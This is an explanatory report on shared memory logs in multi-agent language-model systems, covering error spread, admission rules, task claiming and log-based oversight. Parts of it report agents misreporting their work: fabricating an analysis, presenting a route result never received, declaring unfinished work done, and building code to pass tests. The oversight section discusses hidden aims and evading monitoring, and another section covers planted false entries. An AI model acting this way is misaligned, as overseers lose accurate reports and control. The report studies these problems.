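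### How one false entry spreads

Suppose that a clear bottle by the kitchen sink contains white vinegar, but the camera model takes it for water. Three other components then use its entry:

| No. | Writer | Entry | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera model | The clear bottle by the sink probably contains water. | Camera image |
| 2 | Planner | Fill the dog's bowl from the water bottle by the sink. | 1 |
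| 3 | Shopping model | There is bottled water in the kitchen. Buy none. | 2 |
| 4 | Summariser | The kitchen has bottled water, by the sink. | 2, 3 |

Entry 2 drops the word "probably." By entry 4, the log contains four lines that agree, all based on a single image. A component that treated each line as separate evidence would be more confident than the camera model was.

An outdated entry can spread in the same way. If the bottle did contain water and somebody then drank it, entries 2 to 4 would still describe water that is gone. Models often miss such changes when nobody states them explicitly. AAIF cites STALE, a test of 400 scenarios in which later evidence makes an earlier memory invalid without directly contradicting it. The strongest model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 55 percent accuracy. Models sometimes recognised that information was out of date but did not adjust their later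 behaviour.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of a falsehood much as epidemiologists model an infection. A simplified version shows what the spread depends on. Let *s* be the probability that an agent currently accepts the claim, *β* the chance that it adopts the claim from any one agent that accepts it, and *δ* the chance that it drops the claim through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check. If *n* agents all read one another, then

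*s*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*s*ₜ + (1 − *s*ₜ)[1 − (1 − *βs*ₜ)ⁿ⁻¹]

When *s* is small, the term in square brackets is approximately (*n* − 1)*βs*, so the claim spreads if (*n* − 1)*β* is greater than *δ* and otherwise dies out. With six agents, *β* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.3, (*n* − 1)*β* is 0.5 and the claim spreads. If subscriptions limited each agent to reading two others, the value would be 0.2 and the claim would die out. A log makes it harder for a claim to die out, because entry 1 stays there after every agent has dropped the claim, and a later reader can pick it up again.

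### Measurements of spread

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements for a shared store. Teams of six agents worked for six rounds, reading invented source documents and one another's stored claims. A separate reader model then answered a question using only the store. The researchers ran the experiment with Claude Opus 5 and three smaller open models. When the store held one false claim and no competing true claim, the reader repeated the false claim in 97 to 99 percent of trials, depending on the model.

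That figure is partly a result of the set-up. The facts were fictional and the reader had no other source, so it had no way to know that the claim was false. The figure shows how completely a reader depends on a store when it can't check anything. A component that could look at the bottle might do better.

A true claim beside the false one helped considerably. The reader then gave only the false answer in 15 percent of 160 trials and gave both answers in another 46. Counting the trials with both answers, Claude Opus 5 repeated the falsehood 16 percent of the time and Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models, 60 percent. The true claim helped less when there were three or more false claims beside it. The reader then gave only the false answer 42 percent of the time, though this group had only 24 trials. All of these trials came from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative source later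 confirmed the truth.

Repetition did less harm than the bottle example suggests. Li and colleagues also ran teams whose members could write to the store but not read from it. With Claude Opus 5, the number of claims per run fell from 8.3 to 2.2, but the number of false claims stayed at about 0.5. The reader's rate of false answers fell only from 27 to 23 percent. Most of the falsehoods had come from the source documents, and the agents mainly added their agreement. This store admitted every claim. Extra agreement might do more damage in a system that counts votes before admitting a claim, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

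The damage an error does also depends on how many agents receive it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into six multi-agent workflows that answered questions requiring several facts. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when the error was in the input that all the agents shared, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The drop also varied with how the agents were arranged. With one model, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent in a mesh of interconnected agents, but only from 34 to 28 percent in a workflow with rounds of feedback. These agents exchanged messages without a stored log, but a log entry that every component reads is more like the shared input than like input given to one agent. This is a reason to limit what each component receives.

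Agents can pass on habits as well as facts through shared memory. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) filled a memory store with answers chosen by an evaluator that favoured length, then gave it to a second agent without that evaluator. With an older DeepSeek model, the second agent's scores differed from those of an agent with an unbiased store by 13.2 on Liu's measure of distance. Having a model summarise the stored answers reduced the difference to 2.0, so summarising can remove an unwanted habit along with useful detail. The effect did not appear with a newer DeepSeek model, or with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single run. A preference for authoritative phrasing did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs.

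Someone may also plant a false entry. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies how a fabricated claim can pass through messages, agents' private memories, and articles that other agents later find by searching. Deleting the claim from one of these places leaves it in the others. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites evidence that harmful content spreads more readily through shared memory than through separate memories. AAIF advises generally that content from an untrusted source should not gain authority just because an agent has stored it.

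### Superseding an entry and tracing its source

In an *append-only* log, a correction is a new entry that names the one it replaces, such as "The clear bottle contains vinegar; supersedes entry 1." The software then marks entry 1 as outdated. Without that mark, a search could return both entries and might rank the old one higher. Overwriting the false entry, as Statler does with its state, would remove the evidence of the mistake.

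Margalit and colleagues tested this in MemClaw by writing pairs of contradictory facts. When the service accepted both, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But a separate duplicate check, which ran first, rejected 206 of the 400 writes. "The bottle contains vinegar" differs from "The bottle contains water" by one word, so a filter that removes near-copies can discard the correction and leave the error. Some of the rejections occurred because the test sentences varied so little. Marking the older fact as outdated took up to about six seconds, during which a component could still read it as current.

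Provenance lets an operator trace a false entry back to its origin. In MemClaw, Margalit and colleagues traced 50 four-entry chains back to their first entries and identified every writer correctly, at a median of about 0.3 seconds per step. But their test program had recorded all the links itself, and working agents may not record them. In experiments by Li and colleagues, agents running on Qwen3.5-9B never declared that a claim came from the shared store.

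Where links are missing, an operator can try to infer which component went wrong. Yu and colleagues did this by measuring how much each agent's work had deteriorated and subtracting what its inputs would explain:

*r* = max(0, Δ*h* − Σ *w*ᵤ Δ*h*ᵤ)

Here Δ*h* is the agent's own decline, Δ*h*ᵤ the decline of an agent *u* that feeds into it, and *w*ᵤ a weight fitted to earlier runs. The agent with the largest *r* is the likely source. This method identified a deliberately disabled agent 77 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent using each agent's decline alone. The method requires a reference run, which an operator investigating a real failure may not have.

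### Review before an entry becomes shared

A system can also check new claims before admitting them to the shared store. Li and colleagues compared several rules for admitting claims. The ranges below cover the four models, and the last column counts only scenarios that contained a true answer.

| A claim enters the store if | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| An agent proposes it | 32–47% | 65–77% |
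| A cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| A language model approves it | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Two apparently independent sources support it | 11–18% | 17% |
| A recent, authoritative type of source supports it without contradiction | 6–9% | 58–65% |

Requiring two sources kept out most true claims, because few of them had a second source. The rule based on source type worked best overall, but it relied on the source's label. When a reworded copy of a false claim was labeled as coming from an official register, the reader gave the false answer in 70 percent of runs. Perfect detection of copies would not solve the problem either, because two independent sources can both be wrong. Li and colleagues tested a version of the two-source rule that used the true record of which sources had copied from which. It rejected every copy, including copies of true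 claims, but admitted 95 percent of the false claims that had a second, independent source.

Checking for consistency had a similar weakness. A-MemGuard, a published defence, compares a claim with its cited sources and with nearby entries. With Claude Opus 5, it withheld about a third of the true claims. It withheld none of the false ones, because each came with a source that supported it.

People can review entries for qualities that are hard to measure. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a human operator approves shared records. Before review began, an automatic memory file had kept three plausible but false entries until an audit found them. After review began, an agent still fabricated an analysis of a source it hadn't read. The operator recorded the incident and approved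 a rule that agents should abstain in such cases. The paper covers one small system, with 12 recorded events and no comparison group.

Human review is slow, and a reviewer may be biased or lack the necessary expertise. Cuadros and colleagues reduce the workload by applying full review only to lasting records that affect several agents. Private notes, archives and the current state of a task follow lighter rules. Most of the kitchen log would count as the current state of a task. Full review would be too slow for it, because spreading liquid would reach the edge of the table before anyone could approve the entry about it.

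### Withdrawing what rested on a false entry

Superseding entry 1 in the bottle example leaves entries 2, 3 and 4 in place. To withdraw them, the software searches for entries that cite entry 1 and finds entry 2, which has no other support. It then searches for entries that cite entry 2 and finds entries 3 and 4. An entry with other evidence should stay. If the shopping model had also seen a receipt for bottled water, entry 3 could stay, but entry 4 would need rewriting because the water was not by the sink.

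MemTX, another 2026 design mentioned by Li and colleagues, performs this kind of rollback using links that the writers declare. If the planner never declared that it had relied on entry 1, the search would stop at the first step and the other three entries would remain. A record of which entries each component read could reveal possible links, but a component may not rely on every entry it reads, so the system might withdraw too many entries.

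Copies outside the log make a mistaken claim harder to correct. AAIF points out that deleting an original leaves its content in any summaries, caches and user profiles derived from it. A component may also still have the claim in its context window or private memory. The planner may already have acted on the claim, too. Withdrawing entry 2 does not remove the vinegar from the dog's bowl, so the robot needs a new instruction to empty it.

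## How agents divide and schedule work through the log

No part of the kitchen robot decides which component acts next, and its three components can manage without this because they have different jobs. A team of interchangeable agents needs some way to decide, because two agents may start the same job while no agent does another. A controller can read the log and choose which agent acts next, or the agents can use the log to choose for themselves.

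### One cycle of a language-model blackboard

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes LbMAS, which applies the blackboard design of the 1970s to teams of language models that answer exam-style questions. A model first creates several expert agents suited to the question, each with a title and a short description. Five standing agents join them. A planner breaks the question into parts, a critic points out errors, a conflict-resolver looks for contradictions, a cleaner removes useless or repeated entries, and a decider judges whether the blackboard contains enough to answer. Each agent runs on either Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen-2.5-72B, chosen at random.

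Suppose the question is: "A recipe for four people uses 300 grams of rice. How much do ten people need if two of them eat half portions?" An invented run might go like this:

| Round | Agents chosen | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner, cook, mathematician | The planner writes "Find the rice per portion, then count the portions." The cook writes "75 g each for ten people is 750 g." The mathematician writes "Two half portions make one, so nine portions need 675 g." |
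| 2 | Conflict-resolver | It names the cook and the mathematician, who discuss the difference in a private space. Each then posts "675 g" on the public board. |
| 3 | Cleaner, decider | The cleaner deletes the entry with 750 g. The decider answers 675 g. |

At the start of each round, the *control unit*, itself a language model, reads the question, the board and the agents' descriptions, and picks which agents will act. The chosen agents write one after another, and each receives the whole public board as its prompt, including entries from earlier in the same round. LbMAS agents have no separate memory, so they rely on the board to know what the team has done. Agents involved in a dispute discuss it in a private space. In the example, the other agents can see that the cook changed its answer, but not what persuaded it.

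The cycle ends when the decider gives an answer, or after four rounds. Han and Zhang also tested a vote in which every agent answers from the final board. The software scores each answer *a*ᵢ by its total similarity to the others and picks the highest:

*V*(*a*ᵢ) = Σ sim(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ), summed over all *j* ≠ *i*

The decider and the vote gave almost identical accuracy. The table below shows the decider's results on three of the six tests and the average over all six.

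| Method | MMLU (general knowledge) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | MATH | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone, reasoning step by step | 81.3% | 35.4% | 62.2% | 74.6% |
| Qwen alone, reasoning step by step | 84.8% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 80.1% |
| ChatEval, a fixed debate between agents | 84.2% | 51.3% | 70.2% | 80.6% |
| LbMAS | 85.4% | 54.0% | 72.8% | 81.7% |

Han and Zhang report an average gain of 4.3 points over step-by-step reasoning across both models, but the gain over Qwen alone is 1.6 points, and Qwen alone beat the mixed team on MATH. When every agent ran on Qwen, LbMAS scored 78.6 percent on MATH, more than Qwen alone, but when every agent ran on Llama, it scored 58.4 percent, less than Llama alone. The choice of models therefore mattered at least as much as the board on this test.

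LbMAS used 4.7 million tokens on the 500 MATH questions, or about 9,400 per question. ChatEval used 5.5 million, and AFlow, which first searches for a good workflow using training questions, used 16.7 million. MultiPersona, another debate system, used 2.2 million but scored 65.8 percent. The token comparison leaves out the single models, which would probably have used the fewest.

The control unit mainly reduced token use. When Han and Zhang removed it and let each agent decide whether to respond, token use on MATH rose to 13.9 million while accuracy stayed within 0.2 points. On MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, token use roughly quadrupled and accuracy changed by half a point or less.

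Scores fell slightly, by 0.5 to 1.6 points, when the cleaner marked redundant entries instead of deleting them. On MATH, the drop was eight questions. However, deletion removes part of the record, as Statler's overwriting does.

A control unit doesn't have to be a language model. In ARIADNE, the contest-programming system of Wei and colleagues, a search algorithm decides which draft program to develop next. It gives each draft *u*, made from an earlier draft *v*, the score

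UCB(*u*) = *X̄*(*u*) + *C* √( ln(*N*(*v*) + 1) / *N*(*u*) )

Here *X̄*(*u*) is the draft's average reward, which depends mostly on the tests it passes. *N* counts visits to a draft, and *C* sets how strongly the search favours rarely visited ones. Suppose *C* is 1 and the search has visited the earlier draft ten times. A draft with nine visits and an average reward of 0.6 scores 1.12, while one with a single visit and a reward of 0.4 scores 1.95. The search will probably try the second, because one visit is little evidence of how good it could become. Test failures and repair notes go onto the blackboard, where later attempts can use them. On the 13 problems of a 2025 regional contest in Shenyang, ARIADNE solved seven within five attempts, compared with five for the best competing system.

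### Helpers that volunteer

A controller can choose the right agent only if it has information about what each agent can contribute. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) study a task where the controller often lacks this information. The system has to answer a question from a *data lake*, a large and loosely organised collection of files, without being told which files are relevant.

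Before any question arrives, a language model sorts the files into groups by name. Each group gets a *file agent*, which opens some or all of its files and notes how they are laid out. When a question arrives, a main agent can take up to ten actions to answer it, such as running code or posting a request for help. The request describes the data the main agent needs but names no recipient. Every file agent and an agent that can search the web read the request, and each decides whether it can help. Replies go on a separate board that only the main agent reads, so one helper's answer can't influence another's. In one example, three of the eight helpers replied, and together they identified every file the main agent needed.

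The closest comparison was a system with the same helpers, in which the main agent called them by name and gave them tasks. These are average scores over three benchmarks:

| Model | Main agent assigns tasks | Helpers volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% |

One biomedical question required patients' ages and a particular protein score. The volunteer system found them in separate files and gave the correct answer, 60. In the system with assigned tasks, the main agent used a more general protein measure from a third file and gave 74 as its answer.

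Salemi and colleagues found that the volunteer system produced larger gains on larger file collections. They report a relative improvement of 211 percent on astronomy questions with 1,556 files, but the scores they list for Gemini 2.5 Pro rise from 8.5 to 18.0 percent, a gain of about 112 percent. On legal questions, the volunteer system was worse at identifying the right files.

On a sample of 50 questions, volunteering cost 1.8 times as much as assigning tasks and took about as long, because the helpers worked in parallel. Parallel replies may also explain part of the gain. One request reaches every helper but uses only one of the main agent's ten actions, so the main agent can consult more helpers before it runs out of actions. Salemi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the helpers' freedom to choose, but they don't separate that effect from the effect of parallel replies.

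In LbMAS, by contrast, letting agents decide for themselves multiplied the cost without making answers more accurate, probably because LbMAS experts have no private information. A one-line description gives the control unit nearly all the information it needs about them, whereas a file agent has information about its files that the main agent has never seen.

### Written ledgers

An orchestrator, a lead agent that assigns all the work, can also keep its own written account of the task. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind from Microsoft. Its Orchestrator directs a web browser agent, a file reader, a programmer and a terminal that runs the programs.

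The Orchestrator keeps two records. One, the *task ledger*, lists facts given in the request, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses, followed by a plan. For example, one test question is which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The birthplaces are facts to look up, and their longitudes then determine the order. The Orchestrator might also record a guess that Honolulu is the westernmost. The ledger labels this as a guess, so the agents can ignore it unless they get stuck.

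Before every step, the Orchestrator answers five questions in the *progress ledger*: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should receive. Each time the team loops or stalls, the Orchestrator adds one to a counter. Once the counter passes two, the Orchestrator works out what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their context windows, so the revised task ledger has to preserve what they learned. According to *AgentX* (2025), a paper that compares such workflows, every agent receives the facts and the plan, but passes on only its reflections on what its tools returned.

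Using GPT-4o and o1-preview, Magentic-One completed 38 percent of tasks on GAIA, a test of general assistants on which people score 92 percent. Its score was statistically level with those of the best systems of October 2024. When Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simple rule for choosing the next speaker, performance fell by 31 percent. This change removed the ledgers, planning, loop detection and explicit instructions together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the written records.

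Fourney and colleagues suspect that Magentic-One's overhead helps on long tasks and causes errors on short ones. Their results on AssistantBench, a test of time-consuming web tasks, fit this explanation. On the hardest tasks, Magentic-One with GPT-4o alone scored 16.9 percent and the best competitor scored 13.3 percent. On the easiest, the scores were 69.9 and 81 percent. The GAIA results showed the opposite pattern, with the o1-preview version leading slightly on the easiest tasks and trailing on the hardest.

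Later systems kept the ledger and added checks. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the Orchestrator needs the user's approval before it adopts a new plan. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a design for mathematical research, gives every job an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. Software checks that every pending job has an owner. Fixed fields also make it harder for an agent to claim progress in vague language, though it could still mark an unfinished job as complete.

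### Two agents and one task list

An orchestrator that assigns every job can prevent two agents from doing the same one. Without an orchestrator, agents have to coordinate through whatever they share. Suppose two programming agents, A and B, are building a recipe app, and a shared file lists two jobs: convert the quantities in recipes, and print a shopping list from them.

| Problem | What happens | Usual remedy |
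|---|---|---|
| Duplicate work | A and B both see that the first job is free, and both start it. | A *claim*: an agent writes its name beside a job before starting. |
| Simultaneous writes | Each opens the file and adds its name to the first job. B saves last and erases A's claim. | A *lock*: only one agent at a time may read and change the file. |
| Abandoned lock | A crashes while holding the lock, and B waits forever. | The lock expires after a set time. |
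| Stale read | A switches the app from ounces to grams. B, which read the file earlier, prints the list in ounces. | B reads the file again before it relies on what it says. |

*Optimistic concurrency control* prevents the lost claim without making agents wait. The software numbers each version of the file. If A and B both read version 7 and A saves first, the file becomes version 8. The software rejects B's save because it is based on version 7. B reads the file again, finds A's claim and takes the second job. However, this check happens only when an agent writes, so B can still act on an outdated version.

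Claiming a task works only if exactly one agent can succeed. Lecture slides from UT Austin list creating a directory as one way to ensure this, since the operating system lets only one program create a directory with a given name. The slides combine this with a separate copy of the files for each agent, so that one agent's unfinished work doesn't interfere with another's.

### What happened when coding agents shared files

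Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, tried the shared task list at large scale while building a web browser. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) reports that agents of equal rank used one file to see what others were doing, claim jobs and update their status. A lock protected the file, but agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

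Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so if each agent must hold it for a fraction *f* of its working time, the team can do at most the work of 1/*f* agents that never wait. The output Lin reports would follow if agents held the lock for around 40 percent of their working time. At one percent, the same lock could serve up to a hundred agents.

Optimistic concurrency control was simpler and more robust, but agents then made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts of the browser. The task list could show that a hard job was unclaimed, but nothing in the design made an agent take it.

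Anthropic's experiment of February 2026 also had no orchestrator, but it got much further. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini explains how 16 agents wrote a program that translates the C language into machine code. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project and exchanged files with the others through Git, a program that tracks and merges changes. An agent claimed a job by adding a small text file, named after the job, to a shared folder. Git refuses changes from an out-of-date copy, so the second agent to claim a job had to fetch the latest files, which included the earlier claim. Since every job had its own file, agents claiming different jobs didn't compete for one lock. Cursor used different models on a different project, so the separate files can't explain the whole difference in results.

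Over two weeks, and for just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. A review quoted by Willison (2026) compares the agents' compiler to a "competent textbook implementation" and finds signs that they designed it to pass tests.

Claiming tasks through the log worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. It stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' own compiler the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault involved one of the remaining files, so different agents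 could find and fix different bugs. Claims could keep agents from duplicating work on the kernel only after someone had split it into separate tasks. They also didn't stop agents from rewriting functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

*An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks unintentionally gave their agents a shared board. The engineers spent four days building a system to help airlines recover from disruptions, and their agents kept plans in the same repository as the code. To catch build failures early, the engineers told the agents to save and share their work continually, which also shared every update to the plans. One agent was writing a search for recovery options while another wrote the component that judged them. Each could see which lines of the other's plan were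 in progress. Finished lines also had notes on how the work had been done, which the other agent needed to connect its part.

The constant updates overloaded the system that automatically builds and tests the code. The engineers switched to sharing only larger pieces of finished work, so the agents no longer got regular progress reports and stale reads became more likely. Edwards-Alexander recommends keeping the board separate from the code, so that agents can update it often without triggering a build. He also doubts that he could reliably reproduce the behaviour, and there was no comparison with agents that couldn't see one another's plans.

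### Isolated workers and a lead

After the shared file failed, Cursor moved to a design in which workers never communicate with each other. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes this design, which Cursor used to build most of the browser. A root planner divides the project into jobs and can hand a whole area to a subplanner, which divides it further. Each worker writes code in its own copy of the project. When it finishes, it writes one *handoff* to the planner that requested the job, covering what it did, what it found, and any concerns or departures from the instructions.

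Isolation reduces how much each agent has to read. The planner doesn't fill its context window with code, and the worker doesn't need to follow the whole project. A mistaken message also reaches fewer agents. Yu and colleagues found that an error reduced accuracy far less when only one agent received it than when all of them did.

Hundreds of workers ran at once, and the system reached about 1,000 sets of changes an hour during a week-long run. Cursor first sent all work through one agent for quality control, then removed that agent because work queued up behind it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the system, so Cursor accepted a small, steady error rate. Fortune (2026) described the resulting software as buggy, incomplete and expensive to produce, and Lin agrees the browser was not meant for outside use.

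The workers' changes still had to fit together, and planners who didn't know about each other sometimes built the same thing twice. In July 2026, Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared the earlier system with a revised one. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual alone. The contrast was sharpest when all agents ran on Grok 4.5:

| | Earlier system | Revised system |
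|---|---|---|
| Running time | Under two hours, before Cursor paused it | Four hours |
| Conflicting changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Major components | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

After four hours, the revised system passed between 73 and 85 percent of a hidden test suite, depending on the models. The earlier one passed between 11 and 77 percent.

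Several of the revisions brought back shared text. Agents now record design decisions in common documents, and code that depends on a decision links to its document. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents. The agents also maintain a length-limited "Field Guide" of unexpected findings, which every new agent receives. Workers tended to overwrite each other's code or abandon their own, so a neutral agent now resolves conflicting changes. Cursor introduced these revisions together with a new version-control system and more review, and didn't measure how much any of them contributed.

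Giving workers narrow, explicit instructions also let Cursor use cheaper models for most of the work. The SQLite project cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in every role, but $1,339 when Opus 4.8 planned and the cheaper Composer 2.5 wrote the code. Both versions eventually passed the whole test suite.

### Which design suits which task

The evidence for these designs comes from different tasks, and only some of it includes a direct comparison.

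| Task | Design with the best support | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions | A shared board with a control unit, by a small margin | Six benchmarks with several competing systems |
| Finding data in a large, unfamiliar collection | Helpers that volunteer | Three benchmarks and four models, compared with assigned tasks |
| Long web and file tasks | An orchestrator with ledgers | One comparison, which removed several features at once |
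| Many independent bugs | Claims in a shared repository | One project, with no alternative tested |
| A large program with connected parts | Planners and isolated workers, with shared design documents | Cursor's own before-and-after comparison |

The comparison of volunteers with assigned helpers is the most informative because both versions used the same models and helpers. But neither version let the helpers read one another's replies, so the comparison doesn't test isolation against a fully shared board. Cursor tried both a shared task file and isolated workers on its browser, but it also changed the division of roles. The improvement may have come as much from assigning responsibility for planning as from isolating the workers.

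How much the jobs depend on one another is probably the best guide to whether to isolate the workers. An isolated worker suits a bug that it can fix without knowing what anyone else is doing. The two Thoughtworks agents each needed details of the other's unfinished work. If they had been isolated, a planner would have had to predict those details or pass them on afterwards.

A single agent may be enough for some tasks. On the exam-style questions, Qwen alone came within two points of LbMAS. But one agent was not enough for the browser. In Lin's first attempt, an agent running on Opus 4.5 lost track of its work and often stopped and declared success when it was far from finished. Cursor gives no single-agent result for SQLite, so its comparison doesn't show how much using a team helped on that task.

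## What an observer can learn from the log

Both people and agents can read a shared log, such as the kitchen robot's file or the task list that Cursor's agents used. Whether this makes a system easier to oversee depends on what readers can conclude from the entries and how often those conclusions are correct.

### The argument for oversight through plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that language agents are much easier to oversee than other AI. A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores the agent's observations, beliefs, goals and plans as sentences. The paper's main example is the simulated town in *Generative Agents*, whose residents kept memories in plain language.

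The sentences in the log help produce the agent's behaviour. The software gives the stored goals and beliefs to the language model, the model writes a plan, and the plan controls the agent's actions. A person who reads the log can therefore learn what the agent is pursuing and predict its next steps, and a simpler AI system could screen plans automatically and stop a dangerous one. In the kitchen example, the robot goes to the sink because the log contains "Fetch the cloth from the sink". To make the robot throw the mug away instead, the planner would first have to write that in the log.

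A reader needs to know how the software uses each file. Depending on the file, "Wipe the table" can be a task for the robot or something it must not do. The language model also remains hard to interpret. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare it to the human brain, noting that people predict one another's actions from beliefs and desires without knowing what individual neurons do.

One objection is that the model could have aims of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model its output controls an agent. They add that its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them. The first reply no longer fits common practice, because developers now train models to work as agents and tell them which tools they control. The second holds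 only if the model has no way to carry information between steps except readable text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also considered evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer, but they could not reproduce the result with GPT-4 and gave it little weight.

As an illustration, they start from an estimate of about 10 percent for the probability that humanity loses control of advanced AI with catastrophic results. By multiplying together several assumed reductions, they calculate that language agents might lower it to 1.9 percent, or even 0.05 percent. Because the reductions are assumed, these figures show how large the effect would be if the argument were right, but they aren't evidence that it is right.

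*Beyond Text-Passing* (2026) argues instead that relying on text alone makes multi-agent systems harder to audit. It proposes storing the state of the world in defined fields, with rules that software can enforce, and keeping an explicit graph of which results depend on which. A rule that an object has only one location would catch the error if a log put the same cloth both at the sink and on the oven door. The paper presents a design but no experimental results. Designers can combine the two approaches by giving each log entry a sentence for people and provenance fields for software.

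### What different records can establish

The table lists several kinds of question an observer might ask about a system, from the kind they can answer most reliably using a log to the hardest.

| Question | Record needed | Example from the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| What did a component write? | The shared log, with nothing deleted | Did the planner order the robot to the sink? |
| What information did it have? | A record of what each component read | Had the planner received the line about the oven door? |
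| What does it claim to believe or intend? | Its statements, with other records to check them against | Did the planner expect a cloth at the sink? |
| Which entry caused the outcome? | Enough to run the system again without that entry | Did the line about the oven door send the robot there? |

For what a component wrote, a complete log with reliable author fields is enough, and software can sort large numbers of entries by content. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) had a language model label agents' messages with one of five categories of information. It agreed with human labels 92 percent of the time. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often also report Cohen's kappa:

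*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.88 in this test, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 33 percent agreement.

To find out what information a component had, an observer needs a *read record*, which lists the entries the component received before each step. Suppose the planner sends the robot back to the sink after the camera model has reported the cloth on the oven door. The retrieval software may have failed to give the planner that report, or the planner may have received it and failed to use it. The log looks the same in both cases, but the two faults need different repairs. The earlier formula, *m*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *L*ₜ₋₁), assumed that each component reads the entire log. If a component reads only a selection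 *R*ₜ, the formula becomes *m*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *R*ₜ), and a log that stores only what components write does not show which entries were in *R*ₜ.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this information helps. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, using software that saved every request to the language model and every reply. An AI reader then tried to identify the component and the step responsible for each failure.

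| Records available to the reader | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No inputs, and no description of the task or system | 54% | 17% |

The missing inputs matter most for finding the exact step. Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When, an earlier collection of 184 failures that contains only the agents' outputs. They judged that developers could not reliably explain at least 21 percent of those failures from the logs.

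Statements of belief and intention are weaker evidence. If the planner writes "The cloth is probably at the sink", an observer knows that it wrote this, but not whether the statement matches what produced its behaviour. Observers can still catch some false statements by checking them against other records. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of Magentic-One, the system with written ledgers, in which an agent presented a distance as the result of route planning, although the transcript showed that it had never received a route.

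### Replaying a run with one entry removed

As with the kitchen log, an experimenter can test an entry's effect by deleting it and rerunning the system from that point. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing agents, expresses the effect as a difference:

Δ*U*(*e*) = *U*(*τ*) − *U*(*τ* without *e*)

Here *τ* is the original run, *e* the entry, and *U* a score for the outcome, such as 1 if the robot goes to the oven door and 0 if it doesn't. If *U* falls from 1 to 0, the entry appears to have affected the outcome.

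However, the outcome can change even when nobody deletes anything. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks. They restarted each task from the beginning three times with the same model at temperature zero, which minimises randomness. The same failure recurred in 68 percent of restarts, but only 41 percent of the failures recurred in all three. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once.

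Their replay tool, SymTrace, reduces this variation by holding the earlier part of the run fixed. It records every reply from the language model and every result from a tool. During a replay, it restarts the system and returns these recorded replies and results, checking that each new request matches the original. At the chosen point, it applies the experimenter's change and lets the system run live. With no change applied, replay reproduced the failure 81 percent of the time. In 52 percent of cases, all three attempts reproduced it.

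Some variation comes from outside the system. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered a request in the original run but rejected it during the replay because there had been too many requests. Reusing earlier steps helps more when there are more of them. The improvement over restarting was about 10 percentage points when the tool could reuse only two or three steps, and 26 points when it could reuse nine or more.

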